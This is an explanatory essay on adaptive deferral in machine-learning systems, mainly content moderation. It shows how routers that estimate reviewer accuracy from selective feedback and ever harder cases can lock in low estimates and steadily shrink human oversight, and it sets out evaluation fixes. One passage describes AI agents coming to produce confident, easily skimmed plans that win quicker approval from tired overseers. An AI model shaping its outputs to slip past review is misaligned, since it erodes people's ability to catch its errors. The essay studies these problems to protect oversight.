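# How adaptive deferral can shrink human oversight, and how to prevent it

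## What adaptive deferral is and how the human role can shrink

Deferral divides decisions between a machine-learning model and people. For each case, software either lets the model decide or hands the case to a person, whose answer stands. In adaptive deferral, the rule for handing cases over changes with the observed performance of the model and the people. Researchers have worked on the idea for chest X-rays, hate speech and the moderation of online posts. Most of the examples here come from moderation, the simplest of these.

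*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, so software has to decide on nearly all of them. Usually, a model scores each new post for how harmful it is likely to be. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and queues only those in between for human review.

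The router decides who handles each case. In this example it is the pair of thresholds. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, call it the rejector, and other papers use other names. The human share is the fraction of cases that people decide, and coverage is the fraction that the model keeps. If people decide 600 of 1,000 posts, the human share is 0.6 and the coverage is 0.4.

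Under deferral, either the model or a person decides each case alone, according to *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions. In the more familiar arrangement, the model answers every case and a person checks the answers. A moderator in a deferral system never sees the posts that the model decides, unless somebody arranges for that separately.

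### The optimal rule

The older approach, rejection learning, considers only the model, which passes a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as a correction, which also considers how accurate the person is. In its skin-cancer example, a model has learned that it is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is very good, the model should pass on even cases about which it is fairly confident. Rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the person is equally reliable on every case.

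Mozannar and Sontag proved what the best rule is when every error counts the same. Write *x* for what the model can observe about a case, *y* for the right answer and *m* for the answer the person would give. The rule is to defer when

> P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max over *k* of P(*y* = *k* | *x*)

The left side is the person's chance of being right on this case. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer given *x*, which is a model's chance of being right if it always picks that answer. So the model defers when the person is at least as likely to be right.

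The expected error on a case is one minus the chance that whoever decides it, the model or a person, is right. Total error is an average over cases, so choosing the smaller expected error for each case also minimises the total. If the model has a 0.80 chance of being right about a post and a reviewer has a 0.85 chance, the reviewer should get it. If the model's chance is 0.97 and the reviewer's is 0.90, the model should keep it. When human decisions take time or money, the designer can add a penalty for that to the person's expected error, and people then get a case only if their advantage exceeds the penalty.

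The rule works case by case, so a reviewer who is worse than the model on average may still be the right choice for many posts. The reviewer may also know things that are missing from *x*, such as the local event a joke refers to, so a person can beat even the best possible model on some cases.

### Why the person's chance is an estimate, and why it moves

The left side of the rule, the probability that the person is right, can't be observed directly. The model produces a score for every case, though the score may be badly calibrated. For the person there is only a record of past answers, from which the router has to infer how the same person, or similar people, would do on the current case. Mozannar and Sontag assume a training set in which each case comes with the right answer and the expert's answer. A deployed system therefore compares two estimates, while the proof of optimality covers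 only the true probabilities.

The early work also treated the person's accuracy as fixed, but it changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Accuracy can also rise as people warm up or learn the task. Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's side of the rule vary over time and have the router learn from the reviewer's recent record. With a simulated reviewer whose accuracy followed that of a real image annotator, this raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The rule should also be updated when staff change, and the method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows both the set of available experts and their skill to change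 from one round to the next.

Most of these methods handle a person whose accuracy changes for outside reasons, such as the time of day. Accuracy that changes because of the routing is harder to handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models this within a single working session. Each case sent to a person adds to their workload, and past a certain point a higher workload lowers their accuracy, so sending a tired person fewer cases protects their performance during that session. But the model resets the workload between sessions, so it doesn't represent what happens to someone who gets few cases for months.

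### The loop

A router that updates its estimate of human accuracy and uses it to decide what people see can set off the following sequence.

1. The router's estimate of human accuracy falls, whether for a good reason or by chance.
2. The model now wins more of the comparisons, so people get fewer cases.
3. The router learns whether people are right only on the cases it sends them, so it collects less evidence about them.
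4. The cases that still reach people tend to be the harder ones, because the model keeps those it handles well.
5. People practise less, and over time may lose skill.
6. Harder cases and weaker skill both produce more errors on the record, and the estimate falls again.

Fewer cases and less evidence are enough to keep a wrong estimate in place, even if the reviewers and the cases never change. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers cannot notice when a tired expert has recovered. The same problem arises when a router chooses among several experts. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), an error in what the system has learned about experts' answers affects both its current prediction and which experts it consults later. Harder cases and lost practice push the estimate further down.

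The support for each step also differs. Missing evidence follows from how deferral works. The shift towards harder cases is an ordinary design goal. When Meta announced its moderation plans in 2026, RTÉ reported that its examples of work better suited to its models included "repetitive reviews of graphic content". For lost practice, the best account of the full feedback loop is theoretical. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who relies more on AI whenever it seems to do better, and whose skill decays without use. If reliance is fixed, skill settles at one level. If reliance adapts, there are two stable end points, one with high skill and little reliance and one with low skill and near-total reliance, and a small difference at the start can decide which one the person reaches. The person in the model chooses how much to delegate, whereas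 under deferral the router chooses, so the result applies only to the extent that the router reacts to performance in a similar way.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

A falling human share does not by itself show that the loop is running. The model may have improved, the people may have become worse, or only the estimate may be wrong. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on one type of post and the model 88%, so the router sends these posts to people. The table shows three ways the router could come to send them to the model instead. The figures are invented.

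| What happened | People's true accuracy | Model's true accuracy | Router's estimate for people | Who should decide these posts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 90% | 93% | 90% | The model |
| Weaker people | 84% | 88% | 84% | The model, while people stay at 84% |
| Wrong estimate | 90% | 88% | 85% | People |

The three rows look the same on a chart of the human share, but they affect errors differently. When the model improves, errors on these posts fall from 10 in 100 to 7. When the estimate is wrong, errors rise from 10 to 12, and nobody sees the rise because the reviewers who would have got those two posts right no longer receive them. When the reviewers get worse, handing the posts to the model is correct today, but errors still rise from 10 to 12. The remedy then depends on why the reviewers got worse. If they were tired, rest will fix it. If they got worse because the router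 had already cut their work, the router is responding to a decline it caused. The three causes can also occur together, and usually the model is improving somewhat at the same time as the others.

Meta's content moderation is a current example of how little outsiders can tell about whether AI is ready to take over from human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on the outside vendors whose staff review posts. Meta says it will judge the new systems by accuracy and deploy them once it has "seen them consistently perform better than our current methods", as quoted by Social Media Today. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, language models took over roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025, and the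 company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays employees' accounts to the Guardian of wrongful removals, trouble with nuance in languages other than English, and teams cut to two-thirds or half of their former size.

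Both accounts can be true. The 13% is an average. If reviewers err on 10 posts in 100, the models err on 8.7, and with a gap that small the models could still be much worse in, say, Amharic. In its statement, Meta did not say whether people and models judged the same posts, or whether the reviewers in the comparison came from teams it had already cut. The staff accounts come from unnamed insiders and include no error rates. The reporting also does not describe a router that updates itself; managers seem to have moved the work in bulk. But the reasoning is the same, and an error in the comparison would have the same effect as it would with a router.

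### What oversight means here

From here on, oversight means that people decide some of the cases and are able to notice and correct the model's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as people monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. The paper distinguishes more and less demanding levels of oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system reaches its limits, and deferral provides this directly. A more demanding level is error detection, where a person recognises a bad output and overrides it. Deferral alone does not provide this, since no one looks at the cases the model keeps.

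Still, the two parts depend on each other. Reviewers who decide posts every day know what current abuse looks like, and the model can be checked against their decisions. The model may also learn from those decisions. The Decoder notes that Meta trained its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 posts a day and ten of them contain a new coded insult. If the router treats these posts like any others, then at a human share of 0.4 reviewers see about four of them a day and will soon be talking about the insult. At 0.05 they see about one every two days, and it probably goes to a different reviewer each time.

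The human role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. The optimal rule minimises the model's errors on the cases it keeps and people's errors on the cases they get, but it doesn't account for people's ability to notice that the model has gone wrong. The human share of cases is whatever results, and each case that moves to the model does so for a defensible reason. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight never arises incidentally and that an organisation has to assign people to it. An accuracy rule leaves people with a role that is incidental in this sense. Mou and colleagues concede that their own method carries this risk, because the model takes over more cases when the method rates the expert as less reliable, which can reduce oversight if the model itself errs. A designer can deliberately add a minimum human share to the problem, as Zhang and colleagues do with a lower limit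 on human workload.

The human share is only a rough guide to oversight, though. A team that decides 5% of posts and also checks a random sample of the model's decisions may catch more of the model's errors than a team that decides 40% and sees nothing else. People can also lose oversight while they nominally approve everything and the human share stays at 100%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related loop, with no router involved, in systems where a person signs off on an AI agent's plans. A tired overseer approves quickly, the approvals count as success in later training, and the system comes to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that encourage even quicker approval.

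## How missing feedback locks in a low estimate of human accuracy

A router learns about a person's accuracy only from the cases it sends them, which researchers call selective feedback. As a result, it corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If its estimate is too high, the person gets more cases and makes more errors than the estimate implies, so the estimate falls. If its estimate is too low, the person gets fewer cases or none, and the router never receives the answers that would have raised it. Lock-in occurs when the router no longer collects the evidence that could reverse its choice.

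### A check on twenty answers

Suppose all cases are equally difficult, and the operator knows that a model gets 85% of them right. The router gives a new reviewer 20 cases, and the operator later learns the right answer to each. If the reviewer scores below 85%, meaning 16 or fewer correct, the router gives every later case to the model. Otherwise the reviewer stays.

A reviewer who is truly right 90% of the time should keep the work. On average this reviewer makes two errors in 20 answers, but the number varies, and four errors are enough to fail. The chance of that is

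> P(4 or more errors in 20) = 1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) ≈ 0.13

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of making no errors, one, two and three. So the router drops about 13% of these good reviewers for good. Their measured accuracy, the fraction correct on the cases they received, averages 78% at that point, and it stays there because no new answers come in.

A reviewer who is truly right 80% of the time should lose the work, but has a 41% chance of passing the check. This error does not last, because the reviewer keeps receiving cases and the record becomes more accurate. After 200 answers, the chance that the record still shows 85% or better is about 4%.

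Keeping the weaker reviewer adds one error per 20 cases until the router detects the mistake, while dropping the stronger one adds errors at the same rate indefinitely.

The 13% figure is for a single check. A router that keeps updating checks repeatedly, and each check can drop a reviewer but none can restore one. How fast the risk grows depends on how much of the record the router scores. If it scores the whole record after every 20 answers, it has dropped 17% of the good reviewers by the 40th answer and 19% by the 60th. The risk then grows slowly, because a long record is steadier. If it scores only the latest 20 answers, each batch carries a new 13% risk, and the router has dropped 51% of the good reviewers after five batches and 76% after ten. A designer who wants the router to follow changes in a reviewer's accuracy, such as fatigue, will naturally have it score only recent answers,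 which makes it drop more good reviewers by accident.

### When a low estimate means fewer cases instead of none

The example is extreme, since many routers would send a reviewer they rate poorly fewer cases rather than none. Older research on how people and organisations learn covers both situations. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered an explanation for risk avoidance and resistance to change, which are commonly attributed to character or culture. They proposed that these tendencies arise because adaptive processes repeat whatever has succeeded. An option that disappoints early is not tried again, so a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about the cat that sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

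Their argument is clearest when the learner avoids the option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains when a low estimate only reduces how much the learner samples. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, takes ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative, and then averages all the payoffs. Across many learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with an average below zero.

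This happens because good and bad luck are equally likely at the start, but bad luck keeps more weight in the final average. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten new ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one new payoff dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3.

Denrell proves that this holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. It also holds for learners who give recent observations more weight. Learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which accounts for sample size, are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of these learners still underestimate the true average, while a minority overestimate it by enough to balance the errors.

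The bias fades as the sample grows, so even infrequent cases will eventually correct a wrong estimate, but the delay matters to the operator. Suppose a reviewer with a true accuracy of 90% starts with 16 correct out of 20, an estimate of 80%. On average, the estimate needs about 20 more cases to reach 85%. That takes one day at 20 cases a day, but about five months at one case a week.

System-wide figures can hide the problem. Suppose the router in the example sends 200 more cases to reviewers who pass the first check and 10 more to those who fail. The average measured accuracy of all reviewers whose true accuracy is 90% is then about 89%, which would not cause concern. Among those who failed, it is about 82%, still below the model's accuracy.

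### What theory says about always choosing the apparent best

A router that gives each case to whichever of the two looks better follows a greedy rule. Computer scientists study such rules in the multi-armed bandit problem, where someone repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs and sees only the chosen option's payoff. They judge a rule by its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. If regret grows in proportion to the number of choices, the rule keeps losing at a constant rate. In the example, dropping the reviewer causes this kind of regret, at 0.05 correct answers per case.

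*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy rule misses the best option with probability at least 0.01 and makes no mistakes after the first trials with probability 0.81. Average regret still grows linearly because, in the rare runs where the rule fails, it keeps failing. Someone who tried the rule a few times would most likely see it work perfectly.

A greedy router can fail even if it uses what it learns about one option to judge another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) examines this for several kinds of problem, including those in which payoffs are a linear function of an option's features. The greedy rule fails on almost all instances of these linear problems, meaning that it has linear regret for at least some amount of starting data. With some positive probability, possibly a very small one, it settles permanently on an inferior option,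 a "decoy". The result therefore doesn't imply that a greedy router usually fails.

Greedy rules can also do well when there are many options, because trying them out already provides some exploration. With a hundred reviewers, a router will probably find several good ones. This protects the system's accuracy but does not help a good reviewer the router dropped along the way.

The more relevant exception is for contextual bandits, where the router sees some information about each case before choosing, as deferral systems do. Earlier work found that greedy rules are near-optimal in linear contextual bandits if the cases are varied enough. In deferral, a reviewer who no longer gets English posts could still get Amharic ones, and good answers on those would raise the router's estimate for English too. This works only if accuracy on one type of case predicts accuracy on the other. If the router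 can assume only that similar cases have similar payoffs, the greedy rule again fails on almost all instances.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves related results about software that decides where police patrol. In its model, one officer covers two regions, and an urn of red and black balls represents the record of past incidents. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the region that colour represents, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour.

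If the two regions have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one ball of each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the region with the higher rate. In a simulation with drug-crime data from Oakland, the urn converged on sending patrols to the busier of two regions 100% of the time, while patrols in proportion to the underlying rates would have gone there 56.7% of the time.

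Not all of this carries over to deferral. The urn counts incidents, so a region's count grows faster just because it gets more visits. A router that divides correct answers by cases doesn't give a reviewer a higher score just for handling more cases. Ensign and colleagues also want patrols in proportion to crime, whereas the optimal deferral rule sends every case of a given kind to the better decision-maker, however small the difference. The relevant result is the one for equal rates. When the only data come from places the system has already chosen, the starting record can determine the outcome, and two equally good options can end up with very different shares of the work.

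The model also includes crimes that residents report, wherever the officer is. When the simulation gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the split moved closer to the true one but did not reach it. The remaining error went away only after the researchers discarded discovered incidents more often in the regions that police visited more often. Some deferral systems similarly receive information about the right answer regardless of who decided the case, and others do not.

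### Where the right answer comes from

For some tasks, the right answer eventually becomes known for every case. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be checked against actual demand, whether a model or a person made it. For other tasks, only a person can supply the answer. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, a post that nobody reviews never gets a label.

| | What the router learns when the model decides | What the router learns when a person decides |
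|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives for every case | Whether the model was right | Whether the person was right, and whether the model would have been |
| The truth comes only from human review | Nothing | Whether the model would have been right, taking the person's answer as the truth |

The router learns nothing about the person's accuracy from cases the model keeps, whether the correct answer arrives for every case or only for reviewed ones. If it arrives for every case, the router still has a complete record of the model's accuracy, so only its estimate of the person can get stuck. If it arrives only through review, the router also doesn't see the model's errors on the cases it keeps, so an overestimate of the model's accuracy gets stuck as well.

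The arithmetic of the 20-answer check also applies to the model. Suppose the model is right on 80% of posts of some type, and the operator wants people to decide these posts unless the model reaches 85%. If reviewers check its decisions on 20 of these posts, it has a 41% chance of passing. The weak reviewer who passed the check was found out later because the answers kept coming in, but no new evidence about the model comes in once it passes, so a mistaken pass is never corrected.

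### A router that reuses the last thing it observed

Mou and colleagues designed a router that learns about the expert only from the cases it defers, and they assume that somebody checks the expert's answers afterwards. They tested it on three tasks with simulated experts. In the first, the system sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cat or truck. To simulate experts for this task, they started from 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 images, and copied the accuracy curves of three whose performance changed over the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another lapsed for about 20 images and recovered. The third improved early on and declined in the second half.

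The second task is reading chest X-rays, and the simulated expert's accuracy follows the pattern of radiology residents tiring over a working week. The researchers exaggerated this pattern and describe it as a stress test. The third task is detecting hate speech in tweets, and the expert's accuracy follows one of three invented curves: steady decline, warm-up followed by fatigue, or improvement with practice. In all of these simulations, the expert's chance of being right depends only on the point in time, not on the difficulty of the case or the number of cases the expert has received.

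The researchers compared two designs with a baseline, an ordinary deferral system that ignores time. The first design learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence and uses no feedback. The second is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. At each step, it receives the current case and feedback on whether the expert got the previous one right.

During training, the network receives that last piece of information at every step. In use, it is available only if the previous case went to the expert. Otherwise the network receives the last observed value again. Suppose the expert gets one image wrong and the router then keeps the next nine. The network receives the signal for "wrong" ten times in a row. In training, that would have meant ten separate mistakes, but here it comes from one mistake and nine images that the expert never saw. The signal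 does not indicate how old it is.

One would expect this to hurt, but feedback still helped slightly in these experiments. The table shows the recurrent network's gains over the baseline on the photographs, in percentage points of accuracy. The last two columns come from a test in which the expert's accuracy suddenly fell by 15 points for five steps, then returned to its curve.

| Simulated expert | Gain, usual pattern | Part due to feedback | Gain during the sudden drop | Part due to feedback |
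|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 3.32 | 0.36 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| Lapse and recovery | 2.15 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Decline in second half | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Most of the gain comes from the pattern over time that the network learned in training. Feedback matters more when the expert departs from that pattern. Without feedback, the network would have done slightly worse than the baseline for the last expert. The gains held up when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though 200 answers per person were too few to distinguish the smallest gain from zero. On hate speech, the recurrent network gained between 0.88 and 1.35 points. On X-rays, it raised the average score for separating images with and without a finding from 0.792 to 0.836 for the main group of residents (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

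Delays reduced the benefit of feedback more than errors did. For the expert who collapsed late, the contribution of feedback fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when outcomes reached the network only every ten steps, and to 0.27 when 30% of the outcomes were flipped at random. This matters for lock-in because a router that has almost stopped deferring has very old feedback.

In the five steps after a sudden drop, the gains returned to their usual level, so the router did not get stuck. But the test was mild, with sequences of 50 steps and drops that lasted five. The network had also learned how accurate the expert usually is at each step, so it can send cases back to the expert even when the last observation was bad. That doesn't help a reviewer who recovers after months, at a time that no training data would predict.

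In another test, the researchers extended the sequences by ten steps and held the expert's accuracy above or below where the training curve had ended. For the expert who had lapsed and recovered, the network beat the baseline by 0.52 points when the expert was ten points worse than in training, and fell short of it by 0.52 when the expert was ten points better. This is what we would expect if the network were slow to detect an improvement, but the evidence is weak because the result went the other way for the expert who declined in the second half. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring just to gather feedback, so that a recovery doesn't go undetected, but they did not test this.

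### When only reviewers can reveal the model's errors

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder situation, in which only human review reveals the correct answer. Its experiments use language models that answer maths problems and medical exam questions. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the share that agree is its confidence level. The system then either returns the model's answer or queues the question for experts, who the paper assumes are always right. The system learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level only from finished reviews. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question waiting in the queue.

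The main comparison is between a greedy and a cautious version of the same rule. The greedy version uses the model's observed accuracy at each confidence level as its estimate. The cautious version uses the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far, so it keeps deferring while there is little evidence. On the medical questions, with the small open model Qwen3-4B, average regret after 100,000 questions was about 2,237 for the greedy version and 100 for the cautious one.

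The greedy version fails in the way the 20-answer check predicts. The model happens to do well on the first few reviewed questions at some confidence level, the system stops deferring questions at that level, and the estimate never changes again. The resulting regret depends on luck. Across 100 runs of the greedy version with one combination of model and maths problems, final regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. In all nine combinations, the runs that deferred less had higher regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95.

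An operator who compared the greedy and cautious versions over only the first few weeks could easily choose the greedy one, which locks in a low estimate of human accuracy. On a set of maths problems, the greedy version had lower regret after 10,000 questions (108 against 130) because it used fewer reviews, but higher regret after 100,000 (1,058 against 421).

The model's confidence can't replace reviews. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, Qwen3-4B was right 79% of the time, and a smaller version of it was right 68% of the time. A rule that treated the share of agreeing answers as the chance of being right had a regret of about 2,579 on the medical questions with Qwen3-4B, higher than the greedy version's.

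Pressure on review capacity also reduces what the system can learn. In simulations with 50,000 questions, raising the penalty for keeping a question waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the number of finished reviews from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Lykouris and Weng make a related point about content moderation, where reviewers' decisions also train the model. A rule that values a review only by its benefit for the current post ignores what the model could learn from the label about later posts.

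Saketos and colleagues assume that experts never err, so their model has no estimate of human accuracy that could be too low. Real operators do doubt their reviewers, and where the truth comes only from review, they need a second source to check reviewers against, such as another reviewer or the outcome of an appeal. Agreement with the AI model is the easiest measure to collect, since the AI can score every case. But an operator who used it would count each AI error that a reviewer corrected as the reviewer's mistake. The estimate of human accuracy would then fall for the kinds of cases where reviewers were most useful, and the router would send more of those cases to the AI.

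## How harder cases make unchanged reviewers look worse

Measured human accuracy can fall even when the operator knows the right answer to every case and scores every reviewer fairly. The router gives the model the cases it handles well and sends the harder ones to people. People also make more mistakes on harder cases, so they get a smaller fraction right even though no reviewer has become worse.

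### A worked example

Suppose each case has a difficulty *d*, and difficulties run evenly from 0 for the easiest case to 1 for the hardest. In this invented example, people are right with probability 1 − 0.4*d* and the model with probability 1 − 0.5*d*, and neither the people nor the model changes. They are equally accurate on the easiest case. People's lead is 0.1*d*, so it grows with difficulty, and on the hardest case people are right 60% of the time and the model 50%.

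The router gives people the hardest fraction *s* of the cases, so *s* is the human share. The difficulty of those cases runs from 1 − *s* to 1 and averages 1 − *s*/2. Putting that average into the two formulas gives

> people, on the cases they receive: 0.6 + 0.2*s*
>
> the model, on the same cases: 0.5 + 0.25*s*

People score 80% if they decide every case, but barely more than 60% if they decide only a few of the hardest. The model's headline accuracy, measured on the whole stream, is 75% whatever the router does.

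Suppose a human decision is worthwhile only if it adds at least 6 points of accuracy. People's lead over the model reaches 6 points at *d* = 0.6, so the right human share is 40%. At that share, people score 68% on the cases they decide, and the model would score 60% on the same cases. The headline figure is 75%.

An operator who compares people's 68% accuracy with the model's 75% will conclude that the model is better. It makes 22% fewer errors, 25 per 100 cases compared with 32 for people. Yet people are the better choice for every case in their queue. Meta's figure of 13% fewer errors could have come from a comparison like this.

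### Two years of cuts

Suppose that every three months the router compares people's measured accuracy with the model's 75%, and cuts the human share *s* by a quarter if people are less accurate. Team accuracy in the table is the accuracy across all cases, whether decided by people or the model, and equals 0.75 + 0.1*s* − 0.05*s*².

| Months | Human share | People, measured | Model, same cases | Model, all cases | Team accuracy |
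|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 75% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% | 75% | 77.6% |
| 6 | 22.5% | 64.5% | 55.6% | 75% | 77.0% |
| 9 | 16.9% | 63.4% | 54.2% | 75% | 76.5% |
| 12 | 12.7% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 75% | 76.2% |
| 15 | 9.5% | 61.9% | 52.4% | 75% | 75.9% |
| 18 | 7.1% | 61.4% | 51.8% | 75% | 75.7% |
| 21 | 5.3% | 61.1% | 51.3% | 75% | 75.5% |
| 24 | 4.0% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 75% | 75.4% |

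Each cut to human oversight makes the case for the next one look stronger. People seem to be 7 points behind the model at the start and 14 points behind after two years. But over the same period, their real lead on the cases they decide grows from 8 points to 9.8.

Team accuracy gives little warning. It never drops by more than 0.65 points in three months, and the total loss is 2.8 points, or about 280 extra errors a day on 10,000 cases. These errors are concentrated in the hardest 40% of cases, where the system's accuracy falls from 68% to 61%. The cuts also save 3,600 human decisions a day. Valued at 0.06 correct answers each, those are worth 216 correct answers, so the net loss is only about 65 correct answers a day. This calculation leaves out the value of people's ability to notice when the model goes wrong, which has nearly disappeared along with their cases.

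The comparison starts to wrongly favor the model when the human share *s* falls below 75%, because people's measured accuracy, 0.6 + 0.2*s*, is then below the model's 75%. People who begin by deciding everything lead by 80% to 75%, but that lead is gone once the model has taken the easiest quarter of the cases. Between 75% and 40%, the router cuts the human share for a bad reason but does no harm, because people's lead on the cases it takes from them is smaller than the 6 points needed to justify a human decision. Below 40%, every cut loses more than it saves, and nothing in the comparison marks that point.

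Two variants of the comparison are worse still. An operator who subtracted the 6-point cost from people's average would never employ a reviewer, because people lead by only 5 points on the whole stream. Another operator might use the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, which is 0.75 + 0.25*s*, or 85% at the right share. People then look worse than the model at every share. A deployed system produces this second comparison by default, because each side's record comes from its own cases.

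### Scoring both on the same cases

The direct fix is to score people and the model on the same cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats handing a case to a person like giving a medical treatment and measures its effect. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the person decides and one if the model does. A doctor sees only one of the two, because a patient either gets the drug or doesn't. With deferral, both can usually be seen, because the model can also answer a case that a person decides without anyone acting on its answer. The same-case gain is people's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the model's. In the example it is 8 points at a 40% share.

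Palomba and colleagues also prove an identity that links this gain to the totals most operators already have:

> team accuracy − model accuracy on all cases = human share × same-case gain

At a 40% human share, reviewers add 78.2 − 75 = 3.2 points overall, which is 0.4 × 8. After the two years of cuts, they add only 0.4 points overall. Most evaluations of deferral report this overall gain, and a manager who sees 0.4 points may well decide that reviewers hardly matter. Dividing the gain by the human share, now 4%, shows that reviewers add almost 10 points on the cases they handle. The division needs only three totals, so an operator can do it without a record of the model's answers to individual deferred cases.

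In real data the gain also grows as the human share shrinks. Palomba and colleagues ran seven deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. People had already labelled every case, so the researchers could set the human share freely. For the most accurate system on tweets containing hate speech, the gain was 1.9 points when people decided every tweet and 29.5 points when they decided about one in ten. On small photographs it rose from 1.9 points to 26.5. An operator who looked only at the averages over all cases would have seen almost no reason to employ people on either task. However, the tweet results probably overstate human accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right answer for each tweet is a majority vote among its three annotators, so the simulated reviewer's own label may have counted toward the right answer.

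The comparison can also favour the model. In a task sorting photographs of galaxies, people did worse than the model on the deferred cases until the model kept about 70% of all cases. When it kept 80% and 90%, people did 7 and 10 points better, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The method needs an answer key that does not come from the reviewer under test. It also needs the model's answers on deferred cases, which are sometimes unavailable. Palomba and colleagues mention that running the model may be expensive or expose sensitive data, and that its owner may not want to show an outside auditor predictions the system never used.

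Even with perfect data, the same-case gain can mislead an operator, because it is an average over the whole queue and the operator has to decide whether people should review the easiest cases in it. In the example, the average gain stays above 6 points until the human share reaches 80%, twice the right share. At a share of 60%, the average gain of 7 points looks worthwhile, but people gain only 4 points on the easiest cases in their queue, so the model should decide those.

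### Comparing at the cutoff

Palomba and colleagues study cases near the deferral cutoff with a regression discontinuity design, a method dating from 1960 for rules with a sharp threshold. Most routers score each case by how much better a person is likely to do than the model, and defer to a person if the score passes a cutoff. Cases just above the cutoff go to people, while nearly identical cases just below it stay with the model. The difference between people's accuracy just above the cutoff and the model's accuracy just below it therefore estimates how much accuracy a person adds at the cutoff.

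In the example, the cutoff for a 40% share is at *d* = 0.6, where people score 76% and the model 70%. The difference is 6 points, exactly the gain in accuracy needed to justify a human decision, so the share is right. At a 4% share, the cutoff is at *d* = 0.96, where people score 61.6% and the model 52%. That gap is 9.6 points, so people should get more cases. The router in the table could have detected this from its own records, as long as they included the right answers for cases on both sides of the cutoff.

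The design assumes that accuracy would not jump at the cutoff for reasons other than routing. Palomba and colleagues suggest that this assumption might fail, for example if reviewers try harder on cases they know the router has deferred. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but an analyst can look for signs that it fails. One is a pile-up of cases on one side of the cutoff, which suggests that somebody is manipulating the scores. Others are differences between the two sides that routing could not have caused, and similar jumps at made-up cutoffs.

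On the artificial dataset, the estimate worked as expected. At the cutoff, people were 36 points worse than the model when it kept 20% of cases and 49 points better when it kept 60%, and team accuracy was highest when the model kept 40% to 50%. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too noisy to distinguish from zero, partly because the test sets were small. The estimate also gives little information about cases far from the cutoff. If an operator's teams use different cutoffs, the method can cover the range between the lowest and highest, under some further assumptions.

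### Adjusting for difficulty

Neither comparison measures how well people would do on the easy cases that the model keeps. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the general form of this problem its name and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

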